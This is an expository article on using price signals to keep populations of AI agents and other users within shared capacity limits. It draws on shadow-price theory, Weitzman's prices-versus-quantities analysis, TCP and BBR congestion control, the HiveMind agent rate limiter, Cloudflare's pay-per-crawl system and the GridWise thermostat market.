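# Price signals for keeping populations of autonomous AI agents within shared resource limits

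## How a price can keep many independent users within a limit

Price-based resource allocation is a way to keep total use of a limited resource within its capacity. The resource's operator charges for each unit, raising the price when demand exceeds capacity and lowering it when capacity is idle. As the price rises, users who gain little from a unit give it up and users who gain more keep it, so total use can fall without anyone deciding how much each user may have. Electricity grids, toll roads and data networks use versions of this method. It may also suit AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own actions toward a goal, now usually built on a language model. Many agents with different owners use the same processors, networks and financial markets, and nobody has authority over all the agents.

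The idea is much older than computers. The economist Léon Walras described markets as groping toward the price that balances supply and demand, a process economists still call *tâtonnement*, the French word for groping. Network engineers adopted the idea in the 1990s. In *Rate control for communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) proved that simple rules for speeding up and slowing down transmissions bring their rates to an optimum that prices on the network's capacity describe.

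### The shadow price

When many users share a resource with a fixed capacity, the aim is to divide that capacity so that it creates the most total value. Each user knows, at best, what a unit is worth to itself, and no planner knows this for everyone. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, point out that solving this problem centrally for a data network would require knowing every user's value function, as well as coordinating potentially all users, because their routes overlap.

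Suppose three agents share 16 units of computing capacity. The small agent values x units at log x, the medium agent at 2 log x and the large agent at 5 log x, using natural logarithms. An agent with x units gains about 1/x, 2/x or 5/x from one more, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. An equal split gives each agent 5.33 units and a total value of 13.39. This split wastes value because another unit would be worth 0.94 to the large agent and only 0.19 to the small one. Moving units to agents that gain more from them raises the total until the next unit is worth the same to all three.

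The standard way to find that point is to attach a multiplier, p, to the capacity limit and subtract p times any overuse from the total value:

log x₁ + 2 log x₂ + 5 log x₃ − p(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 16)

Rearranging the terms gives

(log x₁ − p x₁) + (2 log x₂ − p x₂) + (5 log x₃ − p x₃) + 16p

Each bracket now contains only one agent's quantity. For a given p, each agent can therefore maximize its own bracket, which is its value minus a payment of p per unit, and ignore the others. The quantities that maximize the three brackets are 1/p, 2/p and 5/p units, so total demand is 8/p, which equals the capacity of 16 when p is 0.5. A price at which total demand equals capacity is called a clearing price. At this price, the agents take 2, 4 and 10 units, worth 14.98 in total.

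The multiplier p is also the value of one more unit of the scarce resource, which economists call its shadow price or dual price. With 17 units instead of 16, the best attainable total would rise by 8·log(17/16), or 0.485, which is close to the price of 0.5. *Allocation of Fungible Resources via a Fast, Scalable Price Discovery Method* (Agrawal, Boyd and colleagues, 2021) uses shadow prices to divide several types of hardware among computing jobs, with one price for each type. In a test with a million jobs and four types of hardware, a refined form of price adjustment found the answer in 3.9 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a commercial solver took 300 seconds. Likewise, a network with many bottlenecks has a price at each one, and an electricity grid has a separate price at each location.

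Engineers have also begun to use shadow prices inside AI systems. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used a shadow price to decide how many times a language model should attempt each mathematics question before taking a majority vote. With an average budget of three attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3 got 57.5% right, compared with 53.4% when the number of attempts was random and used slightly more compute. This result supports using shadow prices to divide a limited budget more than it supports using them to influence independent users, because one program did all the calculating and no users were responding to the price.

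### Updating the price

Calculating the price of 0.5 in the example requires knowing the numbers 1, 2 and 5. The operator can instead find it by trial, announcing a price, observing total demand, and then changing the price in proportion to the gap between demand and the limit.

new price = old price + step × (total demand − 16)

This method is called price updating, or dual ascent in mathematics. The operator needs only the sum of the demands and never learns how much each user values the resource. The outcome depends on the step size. Both runs in the table start at a price of 1.

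| Round | Price, step 0.03 | Demand | Price, step 0.1 | Demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 10.5 | 0.20 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 13.4 | 2.60 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 15.4 | 1.31 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 0.32 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 1.22 | 6.5 |

The price settles within five rounds with a step of 0.03 but never settles with a step of 0.1, because demand reacts strongly to price changes near the clearing price of p = 0.5. There, a small rise in price cuts demand by about 32 times that rise (the slope of 8/p is −8/p²), so an error e in the price becomes roughly (1 − 32 × step)·e in the next round. Errors shrink only if the factor 1 − 32 × step lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step below 0.0625. A step of 0.03 gives a factor of 0.04 and removes 96% of the error each round, while a step of 0.1 gives −2.2, so a small error changes sign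 and more than doubles.

The general version of this condition uses elasticity, the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%. With elasticity ε (ignoring the minus sign), clearing price p and capacity K, the step must stay below 2p/(εK). Here ε is 1, which gives 0.0625 again. The safe step is smaller when users are more responsive, but an operator who doesn't know the users won't know their elasticity. A very small step is safer but slower. A step of 0.001 would be safe with far more responsive agents, but in this example it needs about 21 rounds to halve an error. *Distributed Large Scale Network Utility Maximization* (2009) gives the usual guarantee of convergence for a small enough step when every user's value curve is smooth and flattens as use grows. Continuous adjustment would avoid the problem here, but real operators change prices at intervals, and *Second-Order,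 Dissipative Tâtonnement* (2011) notes that the step-by-step form can be unstable where the continuous form is stable.

Past the limit, the problem worsens gradually as the step grows. At a step of 0.07, the price eventually alternates between about 0.38 and 0.74, and demand between 21 and 11. Uchiyama (2023), in *Odd period cycles and ergodic properties in price dynamics*, analyzed the same updating rule for a market of two consumers. With the numbers in this example, Uchiyama's theorem gives chaotic prices for steps between about 0.087 and 0.125, a range that includes 0.1. Above 0.125, the price can fall below zero. Uchiyama also found that long-run average prices stay predictable in the chaotic range. As long as the price stays within bounds, surpluses and shortfalls cancel over time, so demand averages exactly 16. That might be enough for a monthly quota, but it doesn't help a cable or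 a processor that cannot carry 40 units in the second round.

Even with a well-chosen step, the agents' total requests can exceed the limit until the price settles. If the price had started at 0.25, the agents would have requested 32 units in the first round. Agrawal and colleagues scale down every interim allocation until it fits, and *Safe Dual Gradient Method for Network Utility Maximization Problems* (2022) proposes a way to update prices that stays within the limits in every round.

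### What the users have to do

The calculation assumed that the agents respond to the price. If the large agent ignores it and takes 13 units, the other two must fit into the remaining 3, so the price rises to 1 and they get 1 and 2 units, half of what they had. The limit holds, but only the agents that respond to the price reduce their use. If the large agent demands 17 units, its demand alone exceeds the capacity of 16, so no price can bring the total within the limit. Each update would raise the price further and push the other two agents' use closer to zero. Only a hard cap, which refuses or cuts off use regardless of what anyone would pay, can then hold the limit.

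A finite budget changes this result. Suppose the same agent still wants 17 units at any price but has a budget of 13. At a price of 1 it can afford 13 units, the others want 3, and the market clears. So a finite budget can substitute for sensitivity to price, provided that the agent really pays and cannot top the budget up at will. Demand that responds only weakly to price is a milder problem, but it requires larger price increases. To cut demand by 10%, the price has to rise by about 11% if elasticity is 1, but it has to almost triple if elasticity is 0.1.

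Early evidence that language-model agents respond sensibly to prices is mixed at best. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic experiments on double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post prices, with language models in place of people. The markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human ones or not at all, and behavior varied widely across model families and trading roles. Taking or leaving a posted price is easier than trading, so this result doesn't transfer directly. But an agent still has to know what a unit of the resource is worth to it. According to *MarketBench* (2026), older computational markets depended on participants being able to price their own costs and constraints accurately.

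The calculation also treated every agent as a price-taker, a user who takes the price as given and ignores its own effect on it. That is reasonable for one agent among thousands, but the large agent holds 10 of the 16 units and would do better as a strategic user, one that takes its effect on the price into account. If it knows how the others respond, its best choice is to take about 7.5 units, which lowers the price to 0.35 and raises the agent's value minus payments from 6.5 to 7.4. Total use is still 16 units, but the other agents now hold units that the large agent values more, so total value falls from 14.98 to 14.59. Such losses can be bounded, as in the bidding game of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), where selfish play loses at most a quarter of the attainable value.

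Prompt responses to price changes matter as much as honest ones. If the agents act on the previous round's price instead of the current one, the largest stable step in the example falls from 0.0625 to 0.03125. With a step of 0.03, prices still converge, but their swings shrink by only about 2% a round. With two rounds of delay, the largest stable step is about 0.019, so prices never settle with a step of 0.03. Low and Lapsley proved that prices still converge when delays vary from user to user, as long as the gaps between updates have an upper bound and the step is small enough. Their proof assumes fixed conditions; when users come and go, prices can keep up only if the changes are slow relative to convergence. In their test on two networked computers, prices changed every half second and a new sender joined every 40 seconds, and the measured rates closely tracked the calculated optimum.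 An agent that can launch a thousand jobs between two price changes is far outside those conditions.

Engineers who expect fast disturbances combine the price with another control. One design in *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) uses a price to hold a shared limit over the long run and a direct override to handle fast disturbances. The price determines how the resource is divided among users, and the override keeps total use within the limit while the price adjusts.

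The logarithms also assume that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Suppose instead that two agents share the 16 units and each needs 10 or nothing. At a low price both want 10, and at a high price neither wants any, so no single price makes their total demand match the supply. Reasoning by language models is partly like this. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found that the chance of a correct answer stays near zero until the model has written enough text, then rises sharply and flattens. They used one shadow price to divide a fixed text budget among many questions, and gave nothing to questions whose expected gain did not cover the cost. When the budget was tight, accuracy was up to three times that of an equal split. They also state that exactly one price uses up the budget. That seems too strong, because demand drops abruptly whenever a higher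 price excludes a question, although the mismatch should be small with hundreds of questions.

### Prices against quantity limits

A bad first guess at the price does little harm if the operator can correct it every second, but many operators can't. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, is the classic analysis of their situation, in which a planner must fix either a price or a quantity until the next revision. The two choices lead to different results when the planner is wrong, but to the same result when the planner has complete knowledge, because every quantity has a price that produces it (given the usual assumptions about the shape of the curves).

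In Weitzman's model, firms produce a good at a cost that the planner knows only approximately. Under a price, firms change their output when costs turn out higher or lower than expected. Under a quantity order, output stays where it is. The expected advantage of the price is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with output, and B″, a negative number, is how steeply marginal benefit falls. The price is better when the cost curve is the steeper of the two, and the quantity is better when the benefit curve is. Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula, unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs, because it hurts both instruments equally.

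Weitzman extends the analysis to a scarce good in fixed supply, such as gasoline, and it can be applied to shared capacity in the same way. The value users lose by cutting back takes the place of cost, and the harm from missing the limit takes the place of benefit. In the three-agent example, marginal value at a total of X units is 8/X, which falls by about 0.03 per unit near 16. A fixed price is therefore safer if marginal harm rises by less than that with each unit of overuse. This might be true when overuse only lengthens a queue a little, but it isn't when overuse trips a circuit breaker. For cases like the circuit breaker, Weitzman advises that it "doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices."

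In the example, a fixed price can let demand exceed the limit, and fixed quotas can give capacity to the wrong agents. If the planner fixes the price at 0.5 and all three agents value capacity 25% more than expected, demand is 20, which is over the limit. Quotas of 2, 4 and 10 would have kept use within it. If total demand is as expected but the small and large agents have swapped needs, then under the fixed price each agent buys according to its new needs, and the total value is still 14.98. The quotas leave 10 units with the agent that needs them least, and the total value is only 8.54.

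Weitzman finds a stronger case for prices when there are many users whose surprises are independent, because individual errors partly cancel in the total and the price directs more of the resource to the users who should get more. This advantage disappears if everyone's surprises coincide. Weitzman expects this to happen when producers are much alike and use similar technology, which seems to describe agents running on the same language model.

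Weitzman is also skeptical of the common claim that prices need less information. Setting the right price takes the same knowledge as setting the right quantities, and companies, which are free to choose, almost never allocate resources internally by price. Ford and General Motors tried it on a limited scale and gave it up. Updating the price repeatedly partly solves the information problem, since it requires knowing only total demand. But nobody can say in advance how many rounds it will take, and outside a simulation every round affects real users. Weitzman adds that the expected loss from wrongly choosing a price grows without bound as the harm from overuse becomes more abrupt, or as users become more sensitive to price. A planner who is unsure about both has reason to lean toward setting quantities.

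When the supply is known, Weitzman prefers a third arrangement to either, which is to hand out ration tickets for exactly that amount and let people resell them at a market price. In the example, the operator would issue 16 permits. If the agents trade as price-takers, the permits sell for 0.5 each and the agents end up with 2, 4 and 10, whoever held them at the start. Total use cannot exceed 16 even if an agent misjudges its needs. However, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the goods are not perfect substitutes. For example, computing capacity at midnight is a poor substitute for capacity at noon, and letting agents trade permits freely between the two could move use into the hour with less spare capacity.

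## Internet congestion control

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988) traced this and later breakdowns, known as congestion collapses, to the software that computers used to send data, in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. The repairs were made to TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol), which splits data into packets, sends them across the Internet and resends any that go missing. The repairs did not draw on economics, but in the late 1990s researchers showed that the repaired software behaves much like buyers facing shadow prices, although no money changes hands.

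### The collapse and the repair

A TCP receiver returns an acknowledgement for each packet that arrives. If the acknowledgement takes too long, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The old software didn't wait long enough when the network was busy. Round-trip times lengthen and vary more as a network fills up. According to Jacobson, they vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity, and the standard timer could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies lengthened the queue, which made more timers run out and produced more copies.

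A better timer removed most of the needless copies, but senders also had to find out how much the network could carry. Jacobson's rule adjusts each sender's window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once:

1. A new connection starts with a window of one packet. Every acknowledgement raises the window by one, which doubles it with each round trip.
2. When a packet goes missing, the sender records half its current window as a threshold and starts again from one packet.
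3. Below the threshold, the window doubles as before. Above it, the window grows by only one packet per round trip, until the next loss.

Later versions usually skip the restart and continue from half the window. The rule needed no new equipment, because full queues already dropped packets. Damage destroys fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a missing packet probably means a queue was full.

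Jacobson combined slow growth with sharp cuts because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) explains that this combination also evens out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 10 packets per round trip, and they send 3 and 9. The total is too high, so both halve their rates, to 1.5 and 4.5. Each then adds 1 per round trip until the total passes 10 again, at 4.5 and 7.5. After another halving and climb, they reach 5.25 and 6.75. Each cut halves the gap between them, and adding the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged. If both grew by the same percentage instead, one would always send three times as much as the other.

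Jacobson tested the rule on four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, another got 0.5, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the rule, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link. The shares were still uneven, at 8 kilobytes per second for two transfers and 4.5 for the others, because some receivers delayed their acknowledgements. Jacobson concluded that senders can keep total traffic within capacity, but only the routers where flows meet have enough information to ensure fair sharing.

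### Loss as a price

An example from Le Boudec shows the harm a price would have to reflect. Two senders share a link that carries 110 kilobits per second. Beyond that link, the first sender's path can carry 100 and the second's only 10. If the second sends 1,000, it fills the shared link with packets that the next link will discard, and both senders end up with 10. If the second sent only 10, it would still get 10 and the first would get 100. A charge for using the shared link would give the second sender a reason to cut back. TCP uses lost packets instead of a charge to make senders slow down.

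The rule determines how strongly a sender responds. Suppose a fraction p of packets goes missing and a sender has w packets in transit. Each acknowledgement raises w by 1/w, and each loss lowers it by w/2. The window stops drifting when the two effects balance:

(1 − p)/w = p·w/2, so w = √(2(1 − p)/p)

The sender transmits about 14 packets per round trip at a loss rate of 1%, and about 7 at 4%. Quadrupling the loss rate halves the sending rate, so if loss is treated as a price, TCP's demand has an elasticity of about 0.5.

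A packet that crosses two links can be lost at either, so when losses are rare, its sender sees a loss rate roughly equal to the sum of the two links' rates. This matches the theory, in which a sender should face the sum of the shadow prices along its path. Kelly and colleagues proved that such rules reach an optimum, which *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (2003) describes as maximizing the senders' total value minus a penalty for congestion. Senders don't need to know how many links their paths contain or who else is using them.

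Delay can signal congestion, as loss does. A link's queue grows by the amount of traffic above its capacity. The same excess raises the link's price under price updating, so waiting time follows the price automatically. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, a 1994 design called TCP Vegas was the basis for using delay to detect congestion before packets are lost. Low and Lapsley's basic algorithm could not run on the Internet because it required links to send prices to senders and senders to report their rates to links. In their later versions, links estimate the traffic themselves and signal the price by marking a single bit in passing packets.

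The optimum depends on value functions that nobody chose. Kelly's analysis implies that a TCP sender with round-trip time T acts as if a rate of x were worth −2/(T²x) to it. That formula follows from TCP's rule of adding one packet to the window each round trip and halving the window after a loss, and it does not depend on what the data is for. An urgent medical image and a routine backup on the same path therefore get the same rate. TCP keeps traffic within capacity, but it favors the more valuable uses only if the implied values happen to be close to the real ones.

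### Two links and three flows

Kelly and colleagues describe the optimum with a standard called proportional fairness. A set of rates x₁, x₂, … is proportionally fair if, for any other set y₁, y₂, … that fits within the links, the percentage changes add up to zero or less:

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ ≤ 0

Le Boudec proves that exactly one set of rates meets this condition, and that it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the rates.

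Suppose two links in a row each have a capacity of 12 megabits per second. Flow A crosses both links, flow B only the first and flow C only the second. If A gets a rate of a, then B and C can each have 12 − a. The sum of the logarithms of the three rates, log a + 2 log(12 − a), is largest when 1/a = 2/(12 − a), so maximizing it gives A 4 megabits per second and B and C 8 each.

Prices lead to the same rates without a central calculation. As in the three-agent example, an agent that values a rate x at log x demands 1/p at price p. With a price of 1/8 on each link, B and C take 8 each. A uses both links, so it pays 1/4 and takes 4, which fills both links exactly. An equal split of 6 each would fail the fairness test, because moving from it to 4, 8 and 8 lowers A's rate by 33% and raises B's and C's by 33% each.

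TCP's implied value functions are not logarithmic, so it divides capacity differently. Its rates are less sensitive to price, so A gives up less capacity for being charged twice. However, its rates are also inversely proportional to round-trip time, so long-distance flows get less capacity. The table applies Kelly's formulas to the example, assuming losses are rare.

| Rule | A | B and C, each | Total |
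| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rates | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| TCP, equal round-trip times | 5.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| Proportional fairness | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| TCP, A's round trip twice as long | 3.1 | 8.9 | 20.9 |
| Highest total | 0.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

The penalty on distance can also send traffic through more congested links. Kelly describes users who can download from either of two servers. One is nearby but behind two congested links, and the other is farther away but behind only one. If the second server is far enough away, the nearby one is faster, even though using it places twice the burden on congested links. Kelly expects this bias to encourage overuse of short links and too little investment in long ones.

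### Software that does not slow down

Low and Lapsley note that their prices can be part of a user's bill or simply a control signal. On the Internet they are only a control signal, so senders have no financial incentive to slow down. Kelly observes that the design places "a considerable responsibility for cooperative behaviour" on the computers at the edge of the network.

A program can take more than its share without openly breaking the rule. Kelly discusses MulTCP, a variant that adds M packets to its window per round trip instead of one and cuts the window by a fraction 1/(2M) instead of half, so it gets as much bandwidth as M ordinary connections. If three flows share a link of 12 megabits per second and one of them sets M to 4, the rates change from 4 each to 8, 2 and 2. If all three set M to 4, each gets 4 again, but the loss rate rises from 1% to more than 10%. All three are then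 worse off than before, but none gains by being the first to return to M = 1.

The best-documented case of crowding out involves BBR, which Google introduced in 2016 to improve on the performance of loss-based rules. BBR estimates the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time, and is designed to keep in transit only as much data as the path can hold without a queue. Its first version did not slow down in response to packet loss. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) explained why a single BBR flow had been taking about 40% of a link's capacity however many flows it competed with. That is less than a fair share against one competing flow, but four times a fair share against nine.

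The cause is BBR's upper limit on data in transit, which is about twice what the path holds without a queue. Competing flows fill the queue until this limit determines BBR's rate, and nothing in the limit depends on how many competitors there are. Apart from a small correction, the model gives all the loss-based flows together a share of

1/2 − 1/(2X)

where X is the room in the queue, measured against what the path holds without one. If X is 2, the loss-based flows share a quarter of the link, and if X is 1 they get almost nothing. In deep queues BBR falls below half, because it regularly pauses to measure the round-trip time.

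Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, repeated the experiments on a public testbed and found that the model's predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points. They cite an estimate that BBR now carries about 40% of Internet traffic by volume. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, predicted that BBR is unlikely to completely replace CUBIC, a widely used rule based on packet loss, in the near future.

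Google responded by revising BBR. The second version, from 2019, does react to losses, and Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it took less than its fair share against a single loss-based flow. Tests in *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) show how hard it is to share capacity fairly. The first version often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC stayed below 5. The second sometimes dropped below 2. With the third, from 2023, BBR and CUBIC alternated, one rising toward 7.5 while the other fell to 2 or 3.

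Operators can also act at the router, as Jacobson proposed. Under fair queueing, the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn, so a flow that doesn't slow down will mostly delay and lose its own packets. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that the third version of BBR shared bandwidth much more fairly with CUBIC when a commercial Wi-Fi router managed its queues, especially with FQ-CoDel, which includes fair queueing.

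Fair queueing prevents collapse even if no sender responds to losses, but it doesn't prevent waste. In Le Boudec's example, eleven flows share a link of 11 megabits per second and get 1 each. Ten of them then reach a second link, which can carry only 0.1 for each and discards the other 90% of their packets. The eleventh could have used 10 megabits per second if the others had slowed to 0.1. Fair queueing also allocates capacity per flow, so a program that opens ten connections can get ten shares.

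There is also no settled test for whether a new congestion control rule is acceptable. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, a 2026 networking conference paper by Ware, Zhang and colleagues, describes the usual evaluations as inconsistent and inefficient. Cooperation on the Internet has depended heavily on a few operating systems and large companies shipping reasonable defaults. Those defaults offer less protection when anyone can have an AI agent write its own networking code.

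### AI agents behind one rate limit

On April 15, 2026, eleven copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were running at once through one account. Connection errors caused three of them to fail, each of which had already used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure use. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures. The paper's program, HiveMind, sits between the agents and the provider and uses TCP's rule to limit the number of requests in progress. The limit rises by 0.5 while the average response time stays within a target, which is three seconds for Anthropic's service, and halves when responses are slower or an error comes back.

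HiveMind also resends failed requests after a delay that grows with each attempt and varies at random, so that the agents don't all retry at once. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, it refuses all requests for ten seconds and then tries one. Each agent also has a token budget, and HiveMind stops any agent that uses it up.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind on a simulated provider in seven scenarios with 5 to 50 agents. In the scenario with 5 agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. In the other six, 73% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it. They then switched off parts of HiveMind in the scenario with 11 agents.

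| Version of HiveMind | Failed agents, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 0 |
| Without the TCP-style rule | 1 |
| Without resending | 7 |
| Only a limit on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Resending clearly matters most. The TCP-style rule's effect is too small to distinguish from chance, since the complete version lost two agents in the main test of the same scenario and none here. The comparison also puts agents without HiveMind at a disadvantage, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying on their own would overload the provider again, which is plausible given what happened in 1986, but they did not test it. On two real model servers running locally, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers queued excess requests.

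HiveMind does not need the agents to cooperate, because they send requests as usual and the program holds the requests back. This suits one owner with one account. If many owners shared a provider's capacity and each ran a copy of HiveMind, an owner who raised the increase from 0.5 to 5 would gain capacity and leave less for the others, as with MulTCP. The provider would then need its own per-account limits, much as routers need fair queueing.

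### Charging AI crawlers

Websites receive requests from AI programs that other people run. Many are crawlers, which download pages in bulk to train language models or answer users' questions. TCP slows a crawler's downloads when a network link is congested, but the scarce resource may be the website's own processors and databases, and packet losses don't show how busy those are. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from copies stored near them, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that only its main data centers hold.

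The traditional remedy is a file called robots.txt, in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch. Like TCP, it works only with software that complies. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, began a private test of pay per crawl, a system in which a site's owner sets a price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a refusal that states the price and carries the web status code 402, "payment required." It can then repeat the request with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

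Unlike a lost packet, this charge costs the crawler's owner money, and Cloudflare can enforce it by withholding the page. The total grows with use. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per request, a million pages would cost $1,000. But in the version Cloudflare launched, each site had a single flat price per request. The price did not change with the load on the servers, so it worked more like an entrance fee than a shadow price. A flat fee can reduce the total number of requests, but it gives crawlers no reason to avoid busy periods. The system also has to recognize crawlers in order to charge them. Cloudflare asks paying crawlers to identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, but a crawler that passes for an ordinary visitor's browser pays nothing.

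## Electricity prices and the devices that respond to them

An electricity grid is harder to keep within its limits than a data network because power cannot be queued. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and an overloaded line or transformer can fail. In much of the United States, a nonprofit organization called an independent system operator runs the grid and the wholesale market, usually recalculating prices every five minutes. These are shadow prices that people actually pay.

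### Prices at the two ends of a line

Suppose generators at place A can produce power for $20 per megawatt-hour and generators at place B for $60. Customers at B need 150 megawatts, nobody at A needs any, and the line from A to B can carry 100. The cheapest plan costs $5,000 an hour and sends 100 megawatts from A while generating the other 50 at B.

Under locational marginal pricing, the price at each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. That is $20 at A and $60 at B, because the line is full and extra power for B has to come from a local generator. The $40 difference is the shadow price of the line, since one more megawatt of line capacity would let the operator replace $60 power with $20 power. Customers at B pay $60 for each of their 150 megawatts, or $9,000 an hour. The generators receive $5,000 of that, and the other $4,000 is the charge for moving 100 megawatts over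 the line at $40 each.

If customers at B cut their use below 100 megawatts, the line has spare capacity, so the price at B falls to $20 and the charge for the line disappears. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) explains that congested lines make prices differ between locations, and that a grid with enough line capacity has a single price if transmission losses are negligible.

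The operator doesn't have to find these prices by trial and error, because generators state in their offers what they would charge. It knows much less about consumers, most of whom pay a fixed rate and never see the wholesale price.

Grid operators don't rely on prices alone. The calculation that produces the prices also gives an output for each generator, which the operator instructs it to follow. This is called dispatch. The operator keeps other generators in reserve for when actual demand differs from the forecast. If supply still falls short, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, as happened in California in 2000–2001 and in Texas in 2021. Automatic switches also cut off overloaded equipment within seconds or less, whatever the price. Every price experiment on a grid takes place with these hard caps in place.

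### A market for thermostats

Software can adjust a home's heating every five minutes as the price of electricity changes, which few people would do themselves to save a few cents. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects*, tested this on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State from early 2006 to March 2007. They recruited 112 homes and divided them evenly among a fixed rate, a time-of-day rate, a price that changed every five minutes, and a control group. Only the homes with the five-minute price submitted bids. The test also included municipal water pumps, an office building and several generators.

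The participants were spread over a wide area, so the researchers treated them as if they shared one feeder, the local line that supplies a neighborhood. This let them choose the feeder's limit without endangering real equipment. They set it at 1,500 kilowatts for spring and summer, 500 for the fall and 750 for the winter. Each household got an account with real money in it, used it to pay for electricity, and kept whatever remained at the end of the quarter.

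Residents chose a preferred temperature and a comfort setting, and never had to name a price. For a home that needed cooling, the software then calculated a bid:

bid = average price + k × σ × (current temperature − preferred temperature) / (maximum temperature − preferred temperature)

The average price and its standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the price varies, came from the previous 24 hours. The comfort setting determined k and the maximum temperature. Suppose the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour, σ is $25, k is 2, and the resident prefers 72°F but accepts up to 76°F. At 74°F, the thermostat bids $100. It bids more when the house is warmer, so the homes that most need cooling get it first.

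Every five minutes, a central computer sorted the bids from highest to lowest and the supply offers from lowest to highest, and set the clearing price where the two met. Power from the feeder cost roughly the wholesale price up to its limit, and any further supply had to come from local generators at a higher cost. Refrigerators, lights and other uncontrolled devices counted as bids of $9,999, so in practice they ran at any price. Each thermostat converted the clearing price back into a temperature setting. In the example, the air conditioner runs at a price of $90, which gives a setting of 73.2°F, but does not run at $125, which gives 76°F.

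The water heaters had no temperature sensor to base a bid on, so the software switched them off at random, with a probability that rose with the price. At a middle setting, it switched off about 34% of them when the price was one standard deviation above average, and about 48% when it was two standard deviations above. The randomness also kept them from all switching off together.

While demand was below the feeder's limit, the price stayed close to the wholesale price. When demand reached the limit, the price rose, the lowest bidders waited and total use stayed flat. If the price rose high enough to cover the cost of starting a generator, one started and total use could grow again. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimated that the market reduced peak use by about 5% under the 750-kilowatt limit and by up to 20% under the 500-kilowatt limit, compared with what the same devices would have used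 at the average price. The feeder exceeded its limit in only one of more than 100,000 intervals. In that interval, the uncontrolled devices alone needed more than the total supply, and the feeder carried 520 kilowatts, 4% over its limit.

That record depended heavily on simulated generators. In the fall, the load served peaked at 901 kilowatts, about 400 more than the feeder could carry. The only real generator that could supply the feeder was a 30-kilowatt turbine, and the bidding homes could contribute only about 75 kilowatts. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a five-minute market can choose sensibly among many small sources, but weaker evidence that households could have kept a real feeder within its limit.

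The homes had little flexibility in cold weather. In early December, few were warm enough to delay heating, so demand stayed close to what it would have been without the market. When the researchers relaxed the limit at the end of that week, the homes caught up on heating that the high price had only postponed, and for nearly half a day they used more electricity than they would have without the market.

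The thermostats also in effect heated homes in advance, though nobody had programmed them to, because they used extra power in the early morning, when prices were usually lowest. In the fall, this raised the average energy for heating and cooling from an estimated 12.2 kilowatt-hours a day to 14.2, and the average daily peak from 0.8 kilowatts to 0.9. The shift did no harm to the feeder, which had spare capacity at night, but several residents who had chosen settings with deliberate preheating complained that their homes were too warm in the middle of the night.

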